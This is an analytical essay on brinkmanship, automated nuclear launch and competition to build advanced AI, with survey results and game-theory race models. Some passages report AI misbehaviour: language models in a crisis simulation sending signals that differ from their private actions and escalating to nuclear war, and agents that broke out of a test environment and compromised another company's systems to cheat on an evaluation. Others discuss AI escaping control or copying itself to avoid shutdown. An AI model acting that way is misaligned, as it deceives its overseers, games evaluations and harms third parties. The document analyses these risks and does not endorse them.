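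This makes Fuhrmann's theory difficult to test. After any attack, a supporter can say the attacker must not have seen restraint. To his credit, Fuhrmann identified the problem before the attacks on Iran. In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (August 2026), he kept the same conditions and still thought Germany, the Netherlands and Japan were particularly well placed to meet them. All three are American allies, so if nobody attacks them, it will be hard to tell whether latency or American protection was the reason.

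## Handing decisions to machines as a way of raising risk

Giving up control can help a government in brinkmanship, whereas a government that bargains with its ability to build a bomb has to show that it is in control. One way to give up control is to let a machine decide when to launch. An opponent can hope that a president will reconsider at the last moment, but can't expect a computer programmed to fire to do the same.

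In *Delegating Destruction* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz compare an automated launch system to the steering wheel that a driver throws out of the car in a game of chicken. Putting missiles on high alert or giving officers authority to fire also raises the risk, but Powell objected to Schelling that someone still has to choose to launch. Pauly and McDermott allowed one exception, "a preexisting doomsday machine".

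However, a machine that always fires when the other side crosses a line threatens certain disaster rather than a risk of it. In the earlier worked example, such a threat was worth making only if no more than 3 percent of challengers would defy any threat. Automation can make an enormous threat believable without making it worth the risk. Schelling's imaginary box with a roulette wheel avoided this problem because its owner could set the odds of disaster low. A real launch system would also have an element of chance, since sensors and software fail, but its owner wouldn't know the odds.

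### Perimeter and the trouble with secrets

The Soviet Union built a partly automated system of this kind during the Cold War. Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, may still be active in some form. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, someone first had to switch it on. It then monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the Soviet leadership. If the link was down, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker. A human therefore still made the final decision, but an opponent could not easily reach or bargain with that person.

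Moscow did not announce Perimeter, and it became widely known in the West only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) had already satirized this mistake. In the film, the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine but has not yet told anyone about it, and the machine destroys the world without having deterred anyone.

The same worked example shows what the owner loses through secrecy. The owner loses 100 if disaster happens and 3 if it concedes, and 20 percent of challengers defy any threat. Suppose a machine creates a 5 percent risk of disaster whenever a challenger defies its owner, and the owner concedes if disaster doesn't happen.

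| The machine | What challengers do | Owner's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and challengers know about it | 20% defy | 1.6 |
| Real but secret | All defy | 7.9 |
| Fake, but challengers believe in it | 20% defy | 0.6 |
| None | All defy | 3 |

Handing a decision to a machine in secret is worse than not doing it, because the owner runs the risk without frightening anyone. The owner would do best with a fake machine that everybody believes in, since it would frighten opponents without adding the risk. Opponents therefore have reason to doubt that the machine is real, just as they have reason to doubt a leader who acts mad. A driver in a game of chicken can show that he has given up control by throwing his steering wheel out of the window, but it is much harder to prove that a computer program is running and that nobody kept a way to override it.

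Perimeter makes more sense as insurance than as a threat. Leaders who know that their side will retaliate even if an attack kills them have less reason to launch in a hurry on an uncertain warning. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American nuclear strike, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was a computer error and did not report it to his superiors. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own dead hand, and War on the Rocks recounts that they also wanted to deter a nuclear attack. Schwartz and Horowitz were more worried about a government that used a dead hand to keep land it had just taken.

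### Asking the British about an automated Russian threat

Joshua Schwartz, who ran the earlier experiments on madman leaders, and Michael Horowitz tested the idea with three survey experiments in Britain. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version Putin keeps control of the launch, and in the other Russia's AI systems will launch automatically if they detect the NATO attack.

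The first two experiments used members of the public, each of whom read only one version. In the first, one sentence stressed that a computer, "rather than Putin", would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence from the second to make the contrast less stark. The third used Members of Parliament, and because there were so few of them, each read both versions in random order.

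| Sample | Effect of automation on the perceived chance that Russia would carry out its threat | Effect of automation on support for a NATO strike |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | Lower; 20% strongly opposed a strike, compared with 10.9% |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant |
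| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No clear difference, at about 39% in both versions | About 9 points lower |

Automation made the threat more believable to the public but did not make most people want to give in. In the first experiment, between 42 and 47 percent still supported a strike. It is harder to explain why the MPs became less willing to strike, since they did not think the automated threat any more likely to be carried out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or thought that it would give them a better excuse for backing down. Both are possible, but reading the two versions together may also have prompted some MPs to answer them differently.

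In the first experiment, automation also raised the perceived chance that Russia would fire by mistake, even if NATO held back, by just over 13 points. Schwartz and Horowitz think that fear of accidents could help Russia by making the target more eager to yield. But the theory requires that yielding remove the danger, and respondents estimated that automation raised the risk of complying by about as much as the risk of defying. The threat could still work if they expected Russia to switch the system off once NATO gave way. Otherwise, they had little to gain by complying. The MPs saw no greater danger of accidents under automation, so fear of accidents doesn't explain their answers.

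The scenario also removed the hardest part of making such a threat, which is convincing others that the automated system is running. Respondents read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that it was. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that doubt on this point could weaken the effect. In reality, Putin would have to convince people who had watched him make nuclear threats over Ukraine and not carry them out.

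Several governments have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 not to give AI authority over them, and an American law for 2025 calls for a human in the loop, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. Britain and France have made some commitment of this kind, but Russia has not. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls the principle of human control necessary but insufficient, since governments have not agreed on what it means or how to enforce it. A person may formally make the decision while relying on a machine for both the warning and the list of possible responses.

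### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had machines make the leader's choices as well. Three language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, played the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played once against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

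On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The thirty possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the model whose action was replaced knew it was an accident. At least one accident happened in 86 percent of the games.

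Twelve of the games had a deadline, and the models' ranking depended heavily on it. These are the results without the games that models played against themselves:

| Model | Games without a deadline | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses |

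Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it, so its opponents learned they could safely push further. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. This fits Powell's formula, in which a state's resolve rises with what it loses by submitting, because a deadline makes defeat final. But Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with. The sample is also small. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its twelve games, all six would have landed in the deadline games about 3 percent of the time.

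Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made the other side back off. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged from alerts to attacks, and after only 18 percent of those involving tactical nuclear weapons or worse. De-escalating just meant using less violence. The models never chose any of the eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. Their mildest choice was to return to the starting line, which they did in about 7 percent of their moves.

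Claude's signals show one reason threats may have had so little effect. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time, but once the fighting reached nuclear levels, it usually did more than it had announced. Such surprises may win territory, but an opponent can't back down to avoid an attack that Claude hasn't threatened.

A model's move became all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused the other two by escalating moves made by GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and, in the other, a large nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". On Schelling's slope, too, a small slip near the edge is enough to cause a fall. The accidents gave GPT-5.2 no bargaining power, because by the time its opponent could see them there was nothing left to concede.

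### What the models can and can't stand in for

Brinkmanship depends on the risk of a disaster for both sides, but every game in Payne's simulation had a winner, including those that ended in all-out nuclear war. A model about to lose could therefore gain from a strike that would have ruined both sides in a real crisis. Some scenarios also included pressure to act, such as a warning that an opportunity might not come again.

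Khrushchev and Kennedy both made concessions in 1962, which none of these models did in 21 games. Fear did much to restrain the two leaders, and Payne suggests that models may lack it. He also points out that the models' training texts include a great deal of Cold War strategy. Gemini may have been repeating the theory when it wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait", so the simulation can't provide independent evidence that Schelling or Nixon was right about people.

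The tournament is better evidence about the models themselves, and its results are a reason not to treat "AI" as one kind of player. In the same alliance crisis, Claude and Gemini reached threats of all-out nuclear attack within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 went 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. A military that tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without a deadline would have thought it harmless. Newer models have since replaced all three and may behave differently, so anyone who wants to rely on the findings would need to run the games again.

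As Payne himself says, nobody is proposing to let a language model make nuclear decisions. But officers and officials already use such models for analysis and advice, and Samotin (2026) notes that there is still little evidence about how militaries interact with them. People may trust a machine's answer too much or dismiss it too quickly.

### The Chinese ship

A case from the war with Iran suggests what can happen when a military trusts AI too much. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on September 18, 2026, revealed that the American military had nearly intercepted a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarizes the account, which came from four people familiar with the episode.

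An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, which made it look like any other. Commanders began to prepare an interception. Two of the sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and the other two said aircraft were already in the air, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Officials looked more closely at the intelligence, found the error and called the operation off.

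CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, and neither the Pentagon nor the command's Pacific branch responded to its questions. The later stories mostly repeat CNN's, so they don't add independent confirmation. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before.

The evidence supports the claim that an AI error nearly caused an armed boarding. According to The Maritime Executive, a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident. Some claims go further than the evidence supports. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", and Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, argues that the episode could have led to human extinction. A war would have required further decisions in Beijing and Washington, and the American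 navy boarded a freighter during the Cuban missile crisis without starting one. The danger was still real, because a Chinese crew or a nearby warship might have resisted.

Whatever the size of that danger, it gave the United States no leverage. American commanders thought they were stopping a nuclear shipment and did not know that a software error had created a risk. They had made no demand that China could meet to end the danger. The situation would have been different if Washington had announced that AI systems would choose which Chinese ships to board until Beijing made some concession. China would then have known about the risk of a mistake and had a way to end that risk.

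## How AI competition differs from a nuclear standoff

Competition to build advanced AI may also be creating a danger without anyone making a demand. The fear is that companies or governments developing AI at full speed will lose control of what they build. That could cause a shared catastrophe, one that harms every competitor regardless of which one caused it, as a nuclear war would. Gibbons (2026) writes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that analysts have compared AI to more than fifty things, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials, but that the nuclear comparison has won out.

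Much of the literature on this comparison is about regulation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for governing AI from the nuclear field. Whether a competitor could use the danger as leverage is a separate question. Brinkmanship works only if the danger is real, visible to the other side, adjustable by degrees, quick to fall after compliance, and worse for both sides than yielding.

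| | Nuclear crisis | Competition to build advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Who would suffer** | Both sides | Every competitor, if the worst fears are right |
| **Agreement about the danger** | On what the disaster would be, though not on its odds | On neither |
| **Raising it by degrees** | Possible, with imperfect control | Possible, but the danger of each step is unknown |
| **After one side yields** | Most of the danger passes | Much of it may remain |
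| **Losing compared with disaster** | Better, unless survival is at stake | Better for a company; some governments may doubt it |
| **Why the danger exists** | Partly to put pressure on the other side | Mostly as a by-product of seeking a prize |
| **Value outside a crisis** | Deterrence | Daily income and many other uses |
| **Main participants** | Usually two governments | Several companies and governments |
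| **What could do the harm** | Weapons that people control, sometimes badly | People using AI, or the AI itself |

### Do rivals agree that the danger is real?

Some of the best-known people in AI think the danger is large. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent (Bryant, *The Perfect Apocalypse*, 2026). *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) lists estimates of 10 to 20 percent from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, 20 percent from Elon Musk, and 10 to 25 percent from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. According to the magazine Arc, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that smarter-than-human AI would almost certainly kill everyone, whoever built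 it.

These figures don't all measure the same thing. Hubinger's covers ten years, while Yudkowsky and Soares's assumes someone builds the technology. Gunitsky, a political scientist, also warns against reading them like lottery odds, which we can calculate because we know all the possible outcomes. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so the percentages express how confident each person feels.

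Sceptics doubt different parts of the AI catastrophe scenario. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, points out that superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses people in every field, is not guaranteed. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* argues that believers treat it as "quasi-magical". Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, thinks AI is unlikely to overthrow governments by military force, but that poorly controlled AI is already a large-scale threat, especially in military hands. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, compares the likely harm to a nuclear winter rather than a nuclear war, with uncertain disruptions spreading through global systems. Such harm would be hard to use as a threat because it has no clear starting point or obvious culprit.

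During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, people disagreed widely about the odds of nuclear war, but they knew what such a war would be. AI experts disagree about the odds of an AI disaster, and also about whether one is possible at all and what would cause it.

The disagreement affects who has leverage. In the earlier worked example, an ordinary challenger gave way once it believed the risk was above about 1 percent. Suppose the leaders of one company think racing carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, while the leaders of a rival company put it at 0.1 percent. If the first company speeds up to frighten the second, it takes on a risk that only it considers serious. This gives the first company a good reason to stop and its rival none, so the less worried side has the advantage whether or not its estimate is right.

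Governments have expressed different fears about AI. In September 2026, Gunitsky reports, China's state security minister wrote that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, and the country's internet regulator warned that advanced models could escape the closed environments where developers test them. Only the regulator's warning was about a danger that American officials would have the same reason to fear.

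### Can a competitor see how far it has gone?

A developer can raise the risk in small steps by training a larger model, cutting the time for testing, or giving its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) more freedom. It can't tell how much danger each step adds. Schelling's climbers couldn't tell either on their uneven slope, so some uncertainty is compatible with brinkmanship. But the climbers could see the chasm and how close they were to it.

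Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, published at the US military academy, argues that no government is likely to know when a rival has reached superintelligence. After the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb, British and American weather planes collected radioactive dust on paper filters. Some senior American officials still refused to believe the test had happened until they saw more evidence. The first superintelligence will leave no such dust to collect, and people may take a while to agree that it exists. The cheap, capable models of the Chinese company DeepSeek have already surprised American observers. Proposals for states to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance depend on those states knowing when the rival is getting close to superintelligence.

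Segal observes that the best information about AI progress is inside the companies. A government may therefore know little about its own developers' progress, let alone a rival's, and a danger gives no leverage if governments cannot see it.

The danger could also rise without anyone choosing to escalate. The Arms Control Association quotes a July 2026 warning from leading technologists that companies "could be close to automating AI research". AI systems that improve their successors might speed up development beyond what people can understand or control. A jump that sudden would leave rivals no time to increase pressure gradually.

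Accidents give some warning. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to cheat on an evaluation. Bryant puts the number of agents at about 1,200. OpenAI had clearly lost control of them for a time. People who already feared an AI takeover saw the incident as an early sign of one, while Steckler took it seriously without drawing that conclusion. The incident showed that containment can fail, but not how close a catastrophe was.

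### Does the danger fall when a rival yields?

Most of the danger in the Cuban Missile Crisis passed when Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles. The confrontation had created the risk of war, and Kennedy could call off the air strike without giving up what he had won.

In an AI race, the prize is the technology that creates the danger. A developer that drops out removes only the danger from its own work. If five developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 9.6 percent. If one of them stops, the other four still carry a combined risk of about 7.8 percent. They might feel less hurried and spend more time on safety, but each would still have three competitors.

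Each rival has less reason to yield if some of the danger would remain afterward. AI developers may also be unable to remove a danger they have already created. Once a company has released a model for anyone to download, or someone has stolen it, the company can't switch off every copy.

The problem is smaller for systems that stay under their developer's control. A company can cancel a training run or shut down a model on its own servers, much as a government can recall its bombers. A developer practicing brinkmanship would need to use this reversible danger and be sure that it had not become irreversible.

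### Is losing better than disaster?

A company that loses the AI race may lose its customers and its investors' money, which is better than a catastrophe that kills its customers, investors and staff. Governments may see defeat differently. The Modern War Institute quotes a report that compares a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI might let one country destroy another's nuclear weapons before the other country could use them. That country would then lack a secure second strike.

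Powell's formula shows how much such beliefs matter. If the state with 10 percent resolve in the earlier example comes to believe that submitting would cost it 15 instead of 1, its resolve rises to 80 percent, and extra danger will do little to make it back down. If its rival thinks the same way, the two could drive the risk very high before either backed down.

Other writers expect losing the AI race to be more tolerable. The Modern War Institute cites Jeffrey Ding, who argues that technologies as widely useful as electricity take years or decades to spread, and that a country's ability to adopt them often matters more than inventing them first. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, thinks no technological advantage lasts long, because others copy it or find something better. If they are right, governments have good reason to accept second place, but they would have to believe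 this during the race.

### A by-product that pays

Kennedy sent ships towards Cuba partly because the danger would put pressure on Khrushchev. AI companies race because they want to sell the best product, and governments encourage them because they want economic and military power. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI, as Gibbons recounts. The danger comes from the haste, and a competitor would be happy to win the same prize without the danger.

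A danger that arises as a by-product can still become a threat if someone attaches a demand to it. But in the autumn of 2026, people most prominently used the danger to argue for slowing down. In *AIpocalypse Now*, the historian Ferguson (2026) quotes an essay by Amodei saying that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models improve. Ferguson was suspicious of how suddenly nearly everyone seemed to agree.

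Because AI is useful every day, a company that delays a model loses sales and may lose its best users to a competitor. Nuclear weapons can deter an enemy, but they don't bring in revenue. A country that holds out in a nuclear crisis gains nothing unless the other side backs down, while an AI company can profit from every extra day of the race even if none of its rivals ever drops out.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls the nuclear analogy conceptually flawed. AI is a general-purpose technology, so limiting it affects much more than weapons. Its harms may also occur after a sale. Gibbons compares the head of an AI company, who can decide to release a model, with an American president, who can order a nuclear attack alone. The president's order would kill people within the hour, while the executive's decision might cause harm months later,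 when strangers use the model for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons.

The number of companies makes a settlement harder too. Kennedy and Khrushchev could end the Cuban missile crisis by exchanging letters, although each had trouble controlling his own forces. A president who promised to slow American AI would have to make several private companies comply, and a company that promised to slow down could not commit its competitors to do the same. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons.

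### Where the comparison still helps

The Modern War Institute considers the analogy imperfect but useful, arguing that nuclear deterrence theory deals more fully with mutual vulnerability and the control of escalation than any other body of strategic thought. Chakravorti (2026) goes further in *Foreign Policy*, arguing that nuclear weapons are a better model for AI than electrification. He cites similar systemic risks, a shared need for coordination, and early years of brinkmanship, financial speculation and inadequate institutions. Most of these broad similarities would hold even if no AI company ever used danger as a bargaining tool.

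According to Gunitsky, the political scientist Nathan Sears held that nuclear war, climate catastrophe and AI have created "survival interdependence", in which each state's survival depends increasingly on what the others do, whether or not they recognize it. Sears thought that treating such threats as ordinary questions of national security could make them worse. Brinkmanship needs this kind of dependence, since nobody can threaten a rival with a disaster that the rival can escape, but the dependence won't change a state's behaviour unless the state recognizes it.

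In his account of a "second nuclear age", Bracken argues that AI will inevitably enter nuclear forces and strategy, not that competition over AI works like a nuclear standoff. His main example is the tracking of mobile targets such as submarines and missile launchers. He compares this to car insurers combining data from a customer's phone to learn how, when and where they drive.

If AI can find submarines and mobile missiles that have relied on hiding, the risk of nuclear war grows. But the Modern War Institute argues that AI will also help hide them, for example with underwater drones that imitate missile submarines. Both sides may be unsure who is ahead. Cold War theory applies most directly to this part of AI competition, because the feared disaster is nuclear war and both governments already accept that it could happen.

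### The missing hostage

Moratto (2026) argues in *Why the nuclear analogy is wrong for artificial intelligence* that AI rivals will not achieve stability by negotiating a static balance of power modeled on old nuclear doctrines. Nuclear weapons allowed such a balance because adding more of them eventually made little difference. AI has no known level at which a rival's next improvement stops mattering.

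Moratto's objection applies more to deterrence than to brinkmanship. Schelling's tactic doesn't require a permanent balance, and a contest without one may leave more danger to exploit. But the lack of a permanent balance makes an agreement to stop less durable, because either side could gain from the next advance.

Gunitsky asks the more basic question of whether anyone can deter an AI. Nuclear deterrence works because each country has cities and people it could lose. An AI system that has escaped human control has no territory or population to lose. Its developers could threaten to shut it down, but that would deter it only if it expected them to do so and cared about continuing to exist. A system that can copy itself to another server may have little to fear from a shutdown.

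This is a strong argument against bargaining with an AI, but it doesn't rule out bargaining between the people who build it. American and Chinese leaders have plenty to lose, and one could still try to frighten the other. But if an AI system is itself the danger, its builders could agree to end the crisis and still be unable to carry out the agreement.

Gunitsky thinks relations between governments and their armies offer a better comparison. A ruler needs an army strong enough to defend the country, but an army that strong can also overthrow him. Autocrats who fear a coup promote officers for loyalty instead of competence, split up the chain of command and restrict communication between units. Gunitsky compares these precautions to AI safety measures, which work by limiting what a system can do. The precautions make the autocrat's army worse at fighting other states, and a developer that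 restricts its models may likewise fall behind one that doesn't.

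## Whether a shared catastrophe restrains an AI race: two opposed models

Several researchers have built mathematical models of when the fear of a shared catastrophe is strong enough to make competing AI developers slow down. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each tempted to finish first by taking fewer precautions. More teams or more hostility between them can make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks helps a team more than skill does. More surprisingly, the paper found that the danger also rises as the teams learn more about each other.

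Two later models differ on whether the prospect of a shared catastrophe makes competitors more careful. David Tan, a finance researcher, concludes that the size of the catastrophe does not affect how they behave. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh conclude that enough danger can lead even firms that care only about profit to hold back.

### How the catastrophe cancels out

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two countries racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work people can do. In the simplest version, the first to deploy it wins everything and the other gets nothing. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is safe, *V* the value of the prize, *D* the harm each country suffers in a catastrophe, and *I* the cost of deployment. The expected results are:

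- First mover: *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: −(1 − *p*)*D*

Both countries suffer the catastrophe if the AI is unsafe, so the same term appears in both lines, and subtracting one line from the other removes it. Moving first is therefore better than following whenever *pV* is greater than *I*, or when *V* is greater than *I*/*p*. This threshold for deployment does not include *D*.

A country with no rival would ask whether deployment was worth the danger at all. It would wait until *V* reached the break-even level, (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*)/*p*. With *I* = 1 and *p* = 0.8, the two levels are far apart:

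| | *D* = 100 | *D* = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger for deployment** | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| **Break-even level** | 26.25 | 51.25 |
| **Gap (break-even minus trigger)** | 25 | 50 |

Tan calls this gap the "suicide region". Suppose that *D* is 100 and the prize is worth 10. The country that deploys first can expect to lose 13 and the follower to lose 20, so each hurries to be first, although both would be better off if neither deployed. A worse catastrophe makes the gap wider without making anyone wait. (Tan's third proposition subtracts the break-even level from the trigger and says that the result increases with *D*. It actually decreases, but the gap does widen when measured as it is in the table.)

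The likelihood of a catastrophe matters a little more than its size, because the winner gains nothing from an unsafe AI. If *p* falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the trigger doubles to 2.5 and the break-even level rises much further, to 152.5.

Tan therefore expects little from a "warning shot", a limited disaster that convinces both countries that *D* is larger than they thought. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, he calls mutually assured destruction "merely a baseline condition" of the race. If he is right, the shared danger is also useless for brinkmanship, because a country that would race however large the catastrophe can't be frightened into stopping by a bigger one.

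### The assumption about the rival

Tan contrasts the AI race with a nuclear standoff of the kind Powell modelled, in which a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. But nuclear war is also a shared catastrophe, and Tan's formula for the nuclear trigger is identical to his break-even level for AI. The only difference is that he assumes that a country that waits survives in the nuclear case, but that in the AI case its rival deploys anyway, with the same chance of catastrophe.

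A small extension to the model, not made by Tan, shows how much depends on this. Let *q* be the chance that the rival deploys if a country waits, and suppose nothing happens if neither deploys. The trigger is then (*I* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)*D*)/*p*.

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway (*q*) | Trigger if *D* = 100 | Trigger if *D* = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 3.75 | 6.25 |
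| 50% | 13.75 | 26.25 |
| 0% | 26.25 | 51.25 |

The catastrophe drops out of a country's decision completely only if its rival is certain to deploy. With a prize of 10 and *D* = 100, a country should deploy only if it thinks the chance that its rival will deploy is above 65 percent. If *D* is 1,000, that threshold rises to 96.5 percent, so a worse catastrophe gives a country reason to hold back even when it is more suspicious of its rival.

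Tan defends the assumption that the rival will deploy by saying that once a race is under way, the opponent's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". That may be true of a rival about to deploy. But a model that assumes deployment can't show that fear fails to restrain both sides, because it excludes the rival's fear from the start.

Tan also compares leading and following only at a single moment. This leaves out what both countries could gain by waiting, which Tan defers to future work. In the model, safety research raises *p* over time. If the research so far has brought *p* to 80 percent, continuing for the same amount of time would bring it to 96 percent.

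If the countries have different safety standards, the trigger depends on *D* again. Suppose a country thinks its own AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 percent chance. With *D* = 100, letting the rival go first would add 10 to the country's expected loss from catastrophe, so it would deploy first even if the prize were worthless. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and sees it in how the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have justified taking part in the race. A larger *D* makes such a country hurry more, while a country that trusted its rival's safety work more than its own would have a reason to hold back.

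Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, don't assume that the rival will race. Each of two countries chooses at the start whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate, and if either accelerates, both pay a cost for the added danger. Suppose that coming first is worth 100 and coming second 20. If both countries do the same thing, each has an even chance of coming first, but a country that keeps to the normal pace against an accelerating rival has only a 30 percent chance. One country's expected results are then:

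| | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival keeps to the normal pace** | Normal pace 60, accelerate 66 | Normal pace 60, accelerate 46 |
| **Rival accelerates** | Normal pace 34, accelerate 50 | Normal pace 14, accelerate 30 |

With a shared loss of 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. With a loss of 30, neither wants to accelerate if the other holds back. The change comes when the loss exceeds 16, which is the 20-percentage-point increase in the chance of coming first multiplied by the 80-point difference between the prizes.

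The bottom row shows Tan's cancellation. If the rival accelerates, a country does better by 16 if it accelerates too, at either cost, because it bears the cost whatever it does. Both countries accelerating is therefore a stable outcome however bad the catastrophe is, but above a cost of 16 it is no longer the only stable outcome.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this a trust dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates how likely doom must be for mutual restraint to become stable. The threshold is 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that accumulating shared risks could create conditions for cooperation.

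In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that a country might pause even while its rival races. They assume that an AI built by a racing country has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and measure the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely. For two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas imply that each country races if the harm is below about 1.6 times that value. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each will pause if the other does. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

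In Roussel and colleagues' model, the catastrophe doesn't cancel out because a country that pauses puts safety first but can still win. Against an equally able rival that races, it has about an 18 percent chance of winning, which cuts the total risk of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 percent. If pausing meant certain defeat, no catastrophe would be bad enough to make a country pause alone, as in Tan's model. Roussel and colleagues' model therefore supports careful development more clearly than a complete halt.

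They think such a moratorium is becoming more plausible, citing open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. These show that concern has grown, but not that any government puts the cost above 1.6 times the value of winning.

### When both sides can change speed

In the models so far, each side chooses only once, except in a repeated version of Abraham and colleagues' game. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change their speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster may strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or chance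 of a disaster per unit of time, can rise as capability gets further ahead of safety.

A firm that races develops AI at full speed, while a firm that paces limits its AI's capabilities to what safety work can support. Each unit of a firm's own progress raises its profits by *a*, and each unit of its rival's progress lowers them by *b*, where *a* is greater than *b*. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow at *a* − *b* per unit of time until a disaster occurs. If both pace, profits grow more slowly, at *g*(*a* − *b*), but there is no risk of disaster.

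Racing together thus adds (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) to the growth rate. Fudenberg and Koh compare this with the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing exactly as valuable as it is under the real, changing one. The firms do at least as well by pacing together as by racing together if

effective hazard ≥ (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*)

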